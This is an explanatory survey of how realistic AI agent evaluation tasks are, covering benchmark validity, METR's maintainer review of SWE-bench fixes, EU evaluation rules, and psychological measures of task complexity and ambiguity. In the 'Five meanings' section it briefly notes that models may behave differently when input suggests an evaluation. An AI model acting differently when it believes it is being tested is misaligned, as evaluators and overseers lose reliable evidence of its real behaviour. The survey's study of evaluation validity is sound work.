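# Measuring How Realistic AI Agent Evaluation Tasks Are

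## What does it mean for a test task to be realistic?

An agentic evaluation is a test in which an AI model works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter. AI companies, governments and researchers use the scores as evidence of what AI agents could do in real jobs and what harm they could cause. How strong this evidence is depends in part on realism, which is how closely a task's content and conditions match those of the real work it stands for, called the target work. Evaluators often call their tasks realistic, but few have measured how realistic they are.

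### Agents, environments and scorers

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), whose members are nine countries and the European Union, defines an AI agent in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) as a system that pursues goals autonomously. The agent uses tools, makes one decision after another in a loop, and works out for itself how to complete the task. A scaffold, the software around the model, manages the loop and the tools.

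*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) gives a typical example. The paper is from METR, an organization that tests what AI models can do autonomously. In one METR task, the agent receives data in one format and examples of how such data should look in another. It has to infer the conversion rules from the examples and write a Python script that applies them. The task takes a skilled person about 56 minutes.

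An agent's environment is everything it can observe or change, here a computer that holds the files and runs the agent's code. Evaluators often isolate this computer in a "sandbox" so that mistakes cannot affect other systems. The agent might read the files, try a script, see an error message and revise. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, treat this cycle of observation and action in an interactive environment as what makes a benchmark agentic. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. The scorer is the procedure that turns the finished work into a score. Kwa and colleagues score all their tasks automatically, so no person has to judge the script.

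No one will use the converted data, so the result matters only for what it might indicate about other work. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated from results on tasks of this kind and forecast that, if the results carry over to real software work, AI systems would within five years automate many software tasks that take people a month. OpenAI writes in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that evaluation results inform its decisions about deployment and safety. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards institute NIST, lists procurement specialists and business decision-makers among the people who use evaluation reports.

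### Five meanings of "realistic"

"Realistic" often refers to a task's origin. *LiveAgentBench* (2026), for instance, derives its tasks from cases that users posted publicly on the internet. Origin is partly a matter of degree. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes tasks designed by experts, converted from real requests, built inside interactive environments, and built from professional workspaces. Experts can specify requirements most precisely, while tasks built from workspaces preserve the most of how people actually delegate work. The survey describes this as trading control for realism.

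A benchmark made entirely of genuine tasks can still misrepresent the work, because it may leave most of that work out. Wang and colleagues mapped 43 benchmarks onto a US government database of occupations and found the tasks heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, which employ 7.6% of US workers. Management accounted for 1.4% of the tasks, although they estimate that 88% of management work is digital. Checking whether a benchmark is representative therefore requires looking at the whole set of tasks, not just at each task individually.

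Realism also depends on the conditions under which the agent works, namely what information it has, whom it can ask, whether the situation changes while it works, and what the consequences of a mistake are. Epoch AI, a research group, gave an example about information in a 2025 essay. AI models could already write a plausible reply to an email about a possible job faster than any person, but they lacked information about whether the recipient wanted the job and when the recipient was free. Test designers often deliberately remove a task's dependence on such conditions. *LiveAgentBench* takes its tasks from real cases but requires answers that do not change over time, so that a simple text comparison can check them. METR calls features of this kind "messiness" factors and has tried to count them.

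Artificial conditions can make agents look worse as well as better. Most benchmarks stop an agent at some limit, whereas an employer might let it continue. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) points out that if most failures come from interrupted runs, a small gain in efficiency can produce a large jump in the score.

Scoring can be realistic or unrealistic independently of the rest of the task. A scorer that checks only whether an answer is correct can pass work that an employer would send back, for example because colleagues could not maintain it. Designers favor automatic checks because they are inexpensive and consistent, and this preference affects which tasks they include in a benchmark. Wang and colleagues suspect that much of the reason benchmarks concentrate on programming is that clear instructions and easily verified results make programming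 tasks convenient.

The last meaning is believability, the extent to which the model under test takes the test for real use. It matters because, as NAAIMES warns, models may behave differently when something in the input suggests an evaluation. Believability is separate from realism, since a faithful copy of an office task may contain a giveaway, such as an implausible company name, and a crude task may raise no suspicion.

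### How one benchmark can be both realistic and unrealistic

SWE-bench Verified, long a standard test of coding agents, shows that a task can have some of these properties without having others. It contains 500 problems, or "issues", from 12 open-source software projects. The agent receives a project's code and has to fix the issue, and the scorer runs software tests on the result. The tasks are very realistic in origin, because people reported these issues and other people fixed them.

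A realistic task can still be scored unrealistically. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four active maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, reviewed 296 AI-written fixes from five models without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. After adjusting for inconsistency in the maintainers' own decisions, METR concluded that they would reject roughly half of the fixes that had passed the automatic tests. With the same adjustment, acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below the automatic scores. Maintainers rejected some fixes over style and project conventions, and others because they broke different code or failed to solve the reported problem, which the tests had missed.

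The study's conditions also differed from real work, because each agent had one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually receives comments and revises. METR therefore does not treat the gap as a limit on what agents can do, and thinks that better prompting could close much of it. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, and maintainers may judge the work of later models more favorably. The study is still strong evidence that a score of 60% does not mean an agent can resolve 60% of real issues, at least for the models it covered. On representativeness, Wang and colleagues found that the original SWE-bench, from which the Verified version comes, included tasks from only 13% of the work domains in their classification.

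Taking a task out of real work can even break it. SWE-Bench Pro, a successor with longer and supposedly more realistic coding tasks, also draws on the history of software projects. OpenAI had AI agents and experienced engineers audit its 731 public tasks, and estimated that about 30% were broken. Some prompts left out requirements that hidden tests enforced, and some tests rejected correct solutions because they checked for one particular change. OpenAI attributes these problems to the way open-source issues and fixes emerge from long exchanges between contributors and maintainers. Without those exchanges, a task's description, code and tests may no longer match. Requests are often unclear at work too, but workers can usually ask what they mean.

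### Difficulty and length are different things

The broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro were hard in the sense that agents often failed them, but that difficulty had nothing to do with the demands of software development. A designer can also make a puzzle as hard as they like without making it resemble anyone's job more closely. Much real work is easy for people with the relevant background.

Human completion time is another separate measure. METR uses it to compare tasks that have no other common unit, and summarizes an agent's ability as a time horizon, which is how long humans take to complete tasks that the agent is predicted to have a 50% chance of completing. Kwa and colleagues' tasks range from a three-second question about which of four files is a shell script to projects of eight hours or more. One task, which takes a skilled person eight hours, is to speed up a program that tests trading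 strategies, aiming for a thirtyfold improvement. Despite its length, the task has a numerical goal and is scored automatically. Answering the email about a job takes only minutes but depends on facts that are not in the message.

Epoch AI concluded in its essay that the best model's time horizon of roughly an hour did not mean AI could do most things that people do in an hour. It noted that a similar analysis based on chess would have given early-1990s computers time horizons of hours or days.

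Completion time also depends on who does the work. When Kwa and colleagues gave issues from METR's own software to outside contractors, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained that software. The agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times but lower than the maintainers' times would predict, probably because maintainers have knowledge of the project that contractors and agents lack. A realism rating should reflect this difference, which a single figure for a task's length does not show.

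### Construct, reliability, validity and criterion

Researchers who study tests use the term "construct" for something that a test tries to measure and that no one can observe directly. NAAIMES gives "mathematical reasoning" as an example, and skill at software engineering is another. Realism is also a construct if people are to rate tasks for it, so a rating of realism has to meet the same standards as any other measurement.

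Reliability is the consistency of a measurement. If two reviewers give the same piece of work different marks, or one reviewer changes the mark a week later, the mark partly reflects the reviewer or the occasion. For example, METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already merged. Part of the discrepancy may come from the setting, since the issues were old and the reviewers lacked their usual automatic checks. Borderline judgments also seem to have played a part, since the maintainers rated these fixes, on average, as about 90% of the way to being acceptable. METR scored the agents relative to this 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate received an adjusted score of 50%.

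In writing about AI, "reliability" often means how consistently an agent succeeds. Researchers at Princeton University used it this way in a 2026 comment to NIST, in which they urged evaluators to measure reliability alongside accuracy. This differs from the reliability of a test, since a test can give consistent measurements of an agent that succeeds inconsistently.

Validity is how well the evidence supports a given interpretation of a score, so the same score can be valid for one purpose and not for another. METR, for example, accepts that SWE-bench Verified scores are informative and can be used to compare models, but objects to reading them as success rates in real projects. Reliability is different from validity. Software tests may be reliable, giving the same result every time, and still pass code that no maintainer would accept. Construct validity is whether a test measures what it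 is meant to measure, and external validity is whether its results hold outside test conditions.

Checking a prediction requires a criterion, which is the outcome the test is meant to predict. For agentic evaluations, the criterion is performance in real work. Clean measurements of this are seldom available, and METR had to use hypothetical merge decisions instead, with the inconsistency just described. Realism is one reason to expect a score to predict the criterion, but this has to be tested, because a lifelike task could predict real performance worse than an artificial one.

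### Who asks for realistic tests

Several official and semi-official bodies now ask evaluators to pay attention to external validity, mostly in voluntary guidance. *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025), from the research institute RAND, compiles practices for it from psychology, economics and other fields. NIST's draft guidelines of January 2026 cover agents as well as language models, and the trade publication ExecutiveGov lists external validity tied to real-world use among their principles. A second draft, described in NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), explains how an organization could design its own assessment of an AI system's real-world effects. A guide from NAAIMES recommends that test conditions reflect those of actual use "as far as is practical", but leaves the special problems of agentic evaluations to other documents.

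The European Union goes further. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code applies to providers of the most advanced models, a group that the independent experts who led the drafting assumed would include about 5 to 15 companies. Signatories commit to ensuring internal validity, external validity and reproducibility in the model evaluations that form part of a full risk assessment, which they must carry out at least before placing a model on the market. This commitment does not cover the "lighter-touch" evaluations they run at other points in a model's life.

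Signing the Code is optional, but the legal duties behind it are mandatory. The European Commission reports in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that most relevant providers have signed. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to request access to models for evaluation and fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover.

Under the Code's definition, an evaluation has external validity if it is calibrated well enough for its results to be used as a proxy for the model's behavior outside the test. A provider may demonstrate this by documenting the test environment, its diversity, and how it differs from the real-world context. Under a separate provision, signatories should match the expected context of use, for example by giving the model equivalent tools and scaffolding. The definition sets no scale or minimum for external validity,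 so a provider could list every difference between its test and real use without estimating how large any of them is or how much it affects the score.

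## How did organizational psychologists define task complexity?

Measuring how far a test differs from real work requires describing both in the same terms. Organizational psychologists have tried to develop common terms for describing tasks since the 1960s, mostly by defining task complexity, meaning the demands that come from a task's parts, the links between them and how they change over time. They have disagreed about how much complexity depends on the task and how much on the person doing it.

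### What belongs to the task

In 1969 the psychologist J. Richard Hackman pointed out that researchers meant different things by "task". *Missing the Wood for the Wrong Trees* (Beckmann and Goode, 2017) describes four definitions that this line of work produced. A researcher could define the task of writing a monthly sales report by its own properties, such as the figures in the sales file and the wording of the request, or by the behavior it requires, such as adding figures and comparing totals. The researcher could also define it by what people typically do when they write such a report, or by the abilities they need. Beckmann and Goode see little use in defining complexity by typical behavior or by abilities, because the definitions become circular, as in saying that solving complex problems requires the ability to solve complex problems.

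Researchers can also define a task as complex if the people doing it experience it as complex. This is easy to measure with a questionnaire, but a beginner and an expert will rate the same task differently. Comparing a test task with a job requires a description that doesn't depend on who does the work.

### Wood's three dimensions

*Task complexity* (Wood, 1986) proposed one of the two most widely used models of the concept, and AI evaluators have since applied it to agents' tasks. In Wood's model, every task has products, required acts and information cues. A product is what the work creates, such as a finished report. A required act is an activity with an identifiable purpose, and information cues are the pieces of information the performer uses to make judgments during the task.

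*A Missing Piece in the Puzzle* (Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju, 2023) illustrates these terms with a study in which people predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The product is the final decision. The acts are making an initial decision, reviewing an AI model's prediction and making the final decision. The eight cues are the model's prediction and seven facts about the defendant.

Wood derived three dimensions of complexity from these components. Component complexity reflects the number of acts and cues. Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, who used Wood's model to design tasks for factory managers, count the distinct cues in each act and add up the counts:

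TC₁ = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

Here n is the number of acts, and wᵢ is the number of distinct cues that act i requires. If two acts require the same cue, it counts once for each act.

Coordinative complexity reflects how the acts depend on each other:

TC₂ = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ

In this formula rᵢ is the number of other acts whose results act i needs.

Dynamic complexity reflects change. Goh and Pentland (2018), in *Towards a dynamic theory of enacted complexity*, describe it as change in the other two dimensions between two or more points in time. A simple way to turn this into a number is to add up the size of every change, whether up or down:

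TC₃ = Σ ( |TC₁(t+1) − TC₁(t)| + |TC₂(t+1) − TC₂(t)| )

Here t stands for successive points in time, and the vertical bars turn decreases into positive numbers.

A weighted sum, TC = αTC₁ + βTC₂ + γTC₃, combines the dimensions. Figliè and colleagues set α to 1 and β to 2, weights they attribute to Wood, so a dependency counts twice as much as a cue. Salimzadeh and colleagues think it is unclear how the dimensions relate, and report each one separately. Separate reporting seems safer for comparing tests with jobs, because a single total can hide whether a task has many cues or many dependencies.

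### A sales report in two versions

Suppose an employee writes the monthly sales report from one file, which gives net sales for three regions. The employee adds the three figures, calculates the change from last month's total, and writes the new total and the change in the report.

In the harder version, each region's figures are in a separate file, and the employee has to request each file from a different colleague. The files list sales and returns separately, so the employee also has to subtract the returns.

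| Acts | Cues, one file | Dependencies, one file | Cues, three files | Dependencies, three files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request each file | – | – | 3 | 0 |
| Subtract returns in each file | – | – | 6 | 3 |
| Add up the regions | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Calculate the change | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Write the report | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 7 | 3 | 16 | 9 |

Each request needs one cue, the name of the colleague who has the file. Writing the report needs two cues, the total and the change, and depends on the two acts that produce them.

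With one file, nothing changes during the work, so dynamic complexity is 0. With three files, suppose two colleagues reply on the first day and the third does not. The employee must send a reminder, which requires two more cues: whose file is missing and when the report is due. Component complexity rises from 16 to 18. The reminder comes between the original request and the work on that file, so two dependencies replace one, and coordinative complexity rises from 9 to 10. Dynamic complexity is therefore 2 + 1 = 3.

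The one-file report has values of 7, 3 and 0, and the three-file report, as first planned, has values of 16, 9 and 3. Figliè and colleagues left dynamic complexity out of their total, and applying their weights gives sums of 13 and 34.

Waiting alone does not add to dynamic complexity. If the third colleague replied a week late without a reminder, dynamic complexity would be 0 because the required acts and cues would stay the same. The values also depend on how finely the analyst divides the work. If the analyst counted calculating the change and writing the report as one act, the one-file version's component complexity would fall from 7 to 5 and its coordinative complexity from 3 to 1.

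### Wood's indices in use

Published studies also use different counting rules. Salimzadeh and colleagues count the distinct cues in the whole task as component complexity and the number of steps as coordinative complexity. Figliè and colleagues' hardest task, assigning three specialist crews to factory machines, has values of 19 and 6 by their own method, but it contains 16 distinct cues and 5 acts. The gap can be much larger when a study repeats a question, because Salimzadeh and colleagues count each repetition as a further step, however simple the question is. They gave a coordinative complexity of 420 to a study that asked participants 210 questions about quality control in a glass factory. So values from different studies are comparable only if the studies used the same rules.

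Some evidence suggests that the indices predict performance. Figliè and colleagues gave 134 industrial decision-makers three tasks with total complexity of 3, 9 and 31. As complexity increased, participants took longer, reported a higher mental workload and answered less accurately, with most of the drop in accuracy between the second task and the third. But three tasks are few, and these differed in more than complexity. In the easiest, participants had to identify the day in May when a factory's consumption was highest, which has one right answer. The others required judgments, such as which cutting machine would benefit most from switching itself off when idle, and the researchers acknowledge that answers other than theirs could have been reasonable. Ambiguity, rather than complexity, may therefore explain some of the drop in accuracy.

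Tran-Cao, Lévesque and Meunier tested the indices on 15 software maintenance projects at a telecom company. A model based on component and coordinative complexity estimated the effort each project required better than one based on a standard measure of software size. The researchers left out dynamic complexity because it is hard to measure before the work begins.

Goh and Pentland report that *Task Complexity* (Haerem, Pentland and Miller, 2015) reviewed over 700 studies that cited Wood or his contemporary Donald Campbell, and found only one that measured all three of Wood's dimensions. The most common approach is to count only the required acts.

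The counts leave out some features of real work. Salimzadeh and colleagues found no way to express a task's stakes as acts or cues, or to account for information that the performer needs but lacks. Among the 127 articles they surveyed, a clinical decision about a child had the same component complexity as a prediction about nutrition. So a test could match a job on all of Wood's indices and still omit the consequences of mistakes.

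### Paths, conflicts and uncertainty

Campbell's 1988 classification covers some of what Wood's indices leave out. As *The relationship between internet user type and user performance* (2015) summarizes it, complexity can come from multiple paths to a desired outcome, multiple desired outcomes, conflicts between them, and uncertain links between actions and results. The sales report could have all of these. The employee might be able to wait for the missing file or estimate its figures. The finance department might want exact numbers while the sales director wants them by Friday, and it may be impossible to do both. The employee also might not know whether sending a reminder will get a reply.

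Such conflicts can arise without adding acts or cues to a task, so Wood's indices can miss them. Uncertain links overlap with task ambiguity, which psychologists developed separate measures for. Campbell's scheme provides categories rather than counts, and Goh and Pentland note that researchers have rarely turned those categories into measurements.

More paths may not always make a task more demanding. Someone who has to find the best path has more to compare, but someone who only needs an acceptable result may find a shortcut. Drawing on work by Gill and Hicks, Figliè and colleagues give the example of a shopper who flips a coin between two similarly rated pairs of headphones instead of reading a detailed comparison.

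Haerem and colleagues made it possible to count the paths through a task by representing it as a network. Each point is an act by a particular actor, and each arrow leads from one act to another that can follow it. The more paths there are through the network, the more complex the task. Suppose that a report goes through three steps in a fixed order, and that either of two employees can do each step. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 paths, and adding a fourth step doubles the number to 16. If one employee does every step, there is only one path, however many steps there are.

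This approach suits collaborative work better than Wood's indices, which ignore who does what. *Cyber-Human System for Remote Collaborators* (2020), for instance, uses a similar network to represent a helper guiding a worker through a physical task. Each thing either person says or does is an event that supplies cues for later events.

Goh and Pentland applied path counting to the development of a video game. They sorted 2,428 entries from the team's schedules into six types of action, such as building and testing, and four roles, such as design and art, so the network had at most 24 points. They calculated an index of complexity for each three-week phase. The index is logarithmic, like the Richter scale, so a difference of a few units means thousands of times more possible paths. It was 1.56 in the fifth phase, 5.80 in the eighth and 3.16 in the ninth, changes that a single rating at the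 start of the project would not have shown. Complexity rose when design changes sent work back and forth between departments, and fell when developers dropped features to meet a deadline.

The number of paths depends heavily on how researchers group the actions, and the count can include paths that the network allows but nobody followed. The method also needs records of people doing the work. If an evaluator applied it to a benchmark, the rating would depend on whose attempts were recorded.

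### Complexity and difficulty

These counts don't show how demanding a particular person will find a task. A 2012 review by Liu and Li, which Figliè and colleagues summarize, sorts definitions of complexity by whether they focus on the task's structure, the mental resources it requires, or the interaction between task, environment and performer. Liu and Li also distinguish objective complexity, which an analyst can calculate in advance, from subjective complexity, which depends on the person. Their classification helps identify what a given measure leaves out, but it does not itself measure a task's complexity.

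In 1997, Maynard and Hakel studied objective and subjective complexity as separate influences on performance. The distinction helps to explain why METR's outside contractors were much slower than maintainers, who knew the project, at resolving the same software issues. *A Cognitive Load Theory Approach to Defining and Measuring Task Complexity* accounts for this kind of difference by defining complexity in terms of both how many pieces of information interact and what the person already knows.

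Beckmann and Goode distinguish complexity from difficulty. In their framework, complexity comes from the task and the situation, while difficulty is how a person experiences that complexity. Performance scores reflect difficulty, so an evaluator who calls a task complex because many people fail it has measured its difficulty.

They also doubt that totals are the right measure of complexity. They analyzed data from 294 university students who controlled simulated systems, adjusting some variables to bring others to target values. Four systems differed in how many variables they had and how many relationships linked those variables, but neither number was a good indicator of complexity. The largest number of influences on any single outcome was a more promising indicator, since students had to consider those influences together. If this holds more widely, adding a fourth region to the sales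 report would make the task longer and raise its component complexity in Wood's sense, but would hardly make it more complex as long as the employee could deal with one file at a time.

The situation includes how a screen displays information and the story around a problem. Beckmann and Goode warn that a realistic story can make a test less valid. If the test is meant to measure how people learn to control an unfamiliar system, a familiar setting lets them use what they already know instead. Whether a realistic detail improves a test therefore depends on what the test is for. Leaving out something useful, such as a log of earlier decisions, can also add difficulty unrelated to the ability being tested.

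### Rating emergency procedures in nuclear plants

Nuclear plant operators follow written procedures in emergencies, which give analysts a list of required acts. Park and Jung used such procedures to develop the task complexity measure, or TACOM. Park's chapter *Significant Complexity Factors* identifies nine categories of factors in earlier research. TACOM uses five of them: the amount of information, the number of actions, the logical relations between actions, the plant knowledge the actions require, and the difficulty of deciding what to do. Park left out experience and training because a novice with basic training should be able to follow a good procedure.

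The chapter's water tank example shows why counting actions is not enough to measure a task's complexity. If the tank is 50% to 70% full, the operator closes the inflow and opens an outflow valve slightly further. Above 70%, the operator has to choose between increasing the outflow and opening two bypass valves. This takes judgment, because an outflow valve that is already 90% open cannot open much further. If the written step is "open all bypass valves" instead of a separate step for each valve, the procedure has one fewer action, but the operator has to know which valves exist.

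To score a procedure, according to *Quantifying the Contribution of Task Complexity Factors*, the analyst lists its actions in order and identifies the information that each distinct action needs. The analyst then assigns levels of knowledge and decision difficulty to the actions, and draws four kinds of graphs from which to quantify the factors. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Eye-Tracking Evidence for TACOM-Based Assessment of Procedural Task Complexity*, give the weights that combine the results:

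Scope = 0.716 × information + 0.284 × actions

Structure = 0.891 × logic + 0.109 × knowledge

Uncertainty = decision difficulty

TACOM = √(0.621 × scope² + 0.239 × structure² + 0.140 × uncertainty²)

TACOM includes the difficulty of judgment, but it has little effect on the score. A task with a scope of 4, a structure of 3 and an uncertainty of 2 would score about 3.56, and doubling the uncertainty to 4 would raise the score to only about 3.79.

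Xiao and colleagues report that earlier studies found associations between TACOM scores and operators' completion times, workload ratings and unsafe actions. The association with time is the least surprising, because the score rises with the number of actions and each action takes time. Unsafe actions are closer to what the people running a plant need to predict.

Xiao and colleagues tested whether people's eye movements during a task could predict its complexity. In a full-scope simulator, 21 graduate students in nuclear engineering carried out 17 tasks, each part of an emergency procedure, while glasses recorded their eye movements. The tasks' TACOM scores, calculated beforehand, ranged from 2.07 to 4.02. A statistical model predicted each task's score from the eye movements after being fitted to only the other 16 tasks. The correlation between the predicted and actual rankings was 0.78,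 where 1 would be a perfect match, and the model explained 54% of the variation in scores. It explained 65% when the researchers removed task duration from the data, which suggests that the eye movements did not merely reflect how long each task took.

The study mostly tested one part of the measure, because scope alone had a correlation of 0.99 with the total score. The participants were students rather than licensed operators, and different tasks used different screens, which could have affected where people looked. The researchers scored the procedures themselves and did not report whether independent raters would have given the same scores.

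TACOM works on tasks that already have written instructions. If an employee receives a vague request for "the sales figures", they have to work out what it requires before an analyst could count any acts.

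## How have ambiguity and dependence on other people been measured?

A task can be simple but unclear. An employee asked for "the sales figures" may only need to copy last month's total from a file, but unless they know that's what the sender wants, they can't tell whether to send a total, a table by region or a comparison with last year. The three-file sales report described earlier is complex because it has many acts, cues and dependencies, but it is clear because the employee knows what to produce, how to produce it and what a correct report looks like.

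Task ambiguity is uncertainty about what the requester wants, how to do the work or how others will judge it. Researchers have mostly measured ambiguity by asking workers, because counting a task's parts doesn't reveal it. They have usually studied dependence on other people separately. But the two often go together, because a colleague may be the only person who can explain a request.

### Exceptions and known procedures

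In 1967 the sociologist Charles Perrow proposed describing work by two properties. Variety is how often unexpected or new events occur, and analyzability is how far workers can follow a known procedure to deal with them. Daft and Lengel (1986), in *Organizational Information Requirements, Media Richness and Structural Design*, set out the four types of work that result:

| | Few exceptions | Many exceptions |
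|---|---|---|
| Known procedures | Routine | Engineering |
| Judgment and experience | Craft | Nonroutine |

An accountant who meets new tax questions every day but can look up each answer does "engineering" work in this sense. A violin maker may meet few surprises but still have to rely on judgment. Analyzability is closer to ambiguity than Perrow's other property is, because someone without a known procedure has to work out how to proceed.

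Withey, Daft and Cooper turned Perrow's properties into a questionnaire in 1983. Dunegan, Duchon and Uhl-Bien (1992), in *Examining the Link Between Leader-Member Exchange and Subordinate Performance*, gave a slightly modified version to 152 employees of a hospital's laboratory department. Employees rated five items about variety from 1 to 5: how routine their work was, how repetitive their duties were, how many of their tasks stayed the same from day to day, whether people in the lab did repetitive work, and whether they mostly did the same job in the same way. The researchers reversed these scores, so an employee who answered 4 to every item received 2 points for each, or 10 out of a possible 25.

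Four items measured analyzability. Employees rated the extent to which their work had a clearly known way to do it, a defined body of knowledge to guide it, an understandable sequence of steps, and established procedures they could rely on.

The usual reliability figure for such questionnaires is Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer the items that belong together. If answers to every item vary equally, it is

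α = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r)

where k is the number of items and r is the average correlation between pairs of items. Dunegan and colleagues found an alpha of 0.86 for variety and 0.82 for analyzability, which imply average correlations of about 0.55 and 0.53. These are good values, but alpha also rises with the number of items. Ten variety items with the same average correlation would have an alpha of 0.92 without any of them being a better question.

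Variety and analyzability had a correlation of only −0.15, which fits Perrow's view that they vary independently. Employees who had better relationships with their supervisors received higher performance ratings if their work was both predictable and analyzable, or neither. In the other two groups, the link was not statistically significant. This is only modest evidence that the properties matter in combination, because the interaction explained just 2.5% of the variation in performance and the ratings came from the same supervisors. The researchers also split the employees into halves on each scale. Since the average analyzability score was 16.4 out of 20, many people in the "low" half probably had fairly clear procedures.

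### Missing information and conflicting interpretations

Someone who lacks a procedure may lack only a fact, or may not know which facts would help. Daft and Lengel call the first situation uncertainty and the second equivocality. More information reduces uncertainty in this narrower sense. Their example is the game of twenty questions, in which each yes-or-no answer brings a player closer to identifying an object.

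Equivocality means that a situation has several conflicting interpretations. For example, managers who are considering buying another company may disagree about whether it would fit their strategy, and no data can settle the question. They exchange opinions until they agree on what the problem is and what to do about it. Daft and Lengel suggest reproducing this in a laboratory by giving participants contradictory instructions for a game or leaving them to invent the game themselves.

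The uncertainty in the sales report comes from a missing file. Suppose instead that the employee has every file, but the finance department subtracts returned goods from "sales" and the sales department does not. Another file wouldn't settle which definition to use, and might introduce a third, so someone with the authority to choose has to pick one.

*A Tentative Exploration into the Amount and Equivocality of Information Processing* (Daft and Macintosh, 1981) provides some of the evidence that the two work differently. According to Daft and Lengel's summary, work units with more varied tasks processed more information, while people with ambiguous tasks preferred information that was open to interpretation and used their experience to interpret it. *A replication of the amount and equivocality of information processing* (Lind, 1997), which covered 38 work units at one large US company, contradicted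 some of the original findings but confirmed results that Daft and Macintosh had not predicted. Lind suggests that units that process more information can clarify equivocal information and so make their tasks more analyzable. If so, analyzability depends partly on what an organization has already learned, and the same task could be ambiguous at one company and routine at another.

The distinction affects how evaluators should score an agent. A good agent can find a file that the designer has hidden in the test environment and reach the right answer. But if a request has two reasonable interpretations and nobody in the test can say which one is meant, a scorer that accepts only one answer rewards agents for guessing what the designer had in mind.

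### Unclear methods, schedules and standards

Psychologists have also studied ambiguity as a source of stress, under the name "role ambiguity". For decades most used a questionnaire that Rizzo, House and Lirtzman published in 1970. According to Bauer and Simmon's *Role Ambiguity*, a 1985 review found that 85% of studies used it. Wright State University's *Role Stressor Scales* measure role ambiguity by having workers rate six statements, including that they are not sure what others expect of them at work and that their duties are clearly defined. A worker's score is the average of the ratings.

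A single average ambiguity score can't show what is unclear. In *Role conflict and role ambiguity*, King and King (1990) criticized existing measures on several grounds, including their content. Bauer and Simmon report that King and King also found the items imprecise and said they ignored the different dimensions of ambiguity.

Breaugh and Colihan (1994), in *Measuring facets of job ambiguity*, divided job ambiguity into three facets: uncertainty about work methods (how to do the job), scheduling (when to do each part and in what order), and performance criteria (the standards that others will apply). An employee might know how to write the sales report and when it is due, but not whether the director would prefer exact figures late or estimates on time.

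Breaugh and Colihan tested a separate scale for each facet in four studies, and concluded from several statistical analyses that the scales were reliable and valid. Sawyer had found similar evidence in the answers of 402 mental health workers at two organizations. A model that separated the clarity of goals from the clarity of the process for reaching them fit those answers better than a single-factor model.

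These results support measuring different kinds of task ambiguity separately, but researchers have not agreed on a single list of kinds. Sawyer treats ambiguity about goals as a separate facet, while Breaugh and Colihan do not. Bauer and Simmon count four types, adding uncertainty about how to behave. *Developing a measure of work uncertainty* (2013) instead divides uncertainty by whether it comes from resources, the task, or the task's inputs and outputs, and reports support for this division in three samples.

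A list may also fail to carry over to a new group of people. *Validation of the group tasks uncertainty model (MITAG) in a German sample* tested a Spanish questionnaire about team tasks on 501 team members and 104 team leaders at a German research organization. The questionnaire covers clarity, diversity, novelty and conflict between tasks, and its clarity scale combines goals and methods, which Sawyer separated. The German answers did not reproduce the original four factors. Clarity and conflict had already overlapped in the Spanish version, perhaps because both concern a team's objectives. If the factors can change between two groups of human teams, evaluators shouldn't assume that they will hold for tasks given to AI agents.

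### Three forms of dependence

The organization theorist James Thompson distinguished three forms of dependence in 1967. In pooled dependence, people work mostly on their own but contribute to a common result, as the branches of a bank do. In sequential dependence, one person's output becomes another's input. In reciprocal dependence, each person's output is an input for the other, so they have to keep adjusting to each other.

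The sales report could involve any of these kinds of dependence. Three regional managers who each compile their own figures have pooled dependence. The employee who needs their files before calculating a total depends on them sequentially. If the managers correct their figures after seeing the total and the employee then has to revise it, the dependence is reciprocal.

Thompson treated the forms as cumulative, so reciprocal dependence includes sequential dependence, and both include pooled dependence. *Harder than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) therefore classifies a task by the most demanding form it contains. This makes the forms an ordered scale with three levels, although Thompson's scheme doesn't imply that the steps between them are equal.

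Van de Ven, Delbecq and Koenig (1976) compared how much people depended on one another with how they coordinated their work. They ordered the methods of coordination from impersonal ones, such as rules, through personal contact to group meetings. They also considered the effects of task uncertainty and the size of the work unit. According to Daft and Lengel, as dependence increased, people communicated more and relied less on rules and more on personal contact and meetings. Van de Ven and Delbecq (1974) had related the difficulty and variability of tasks to the structure of 120 work units in a government employment agency.

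This research suggests that records of meetings and messages could be used as evidence of dependence, so that researchers don't have to rely only on workers' opinions. But these records only show how people respond to dependence, and a team may meet out of habit or fail to meet when it should. The records also describe a unit's work as a whole, which may include independent and closely connected tasks.

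The number of people involved is a poor substitute for these measures. Barres and colleagues point out that a task with many participants may need little coordination if their activities are mostly independent. How differently the participants see the problem also matters. Daft and Lengel argue that strong dependence between departments creates uncertainty, because one department's action can unexpectedly force another to adapt. They attribute equivocality to differences in training, goals and vocabulary. For example, two engineering departments that depend heavily on each other may manage with shared schedules and databases, while a scientist and a lawyer may have to talk to each other.

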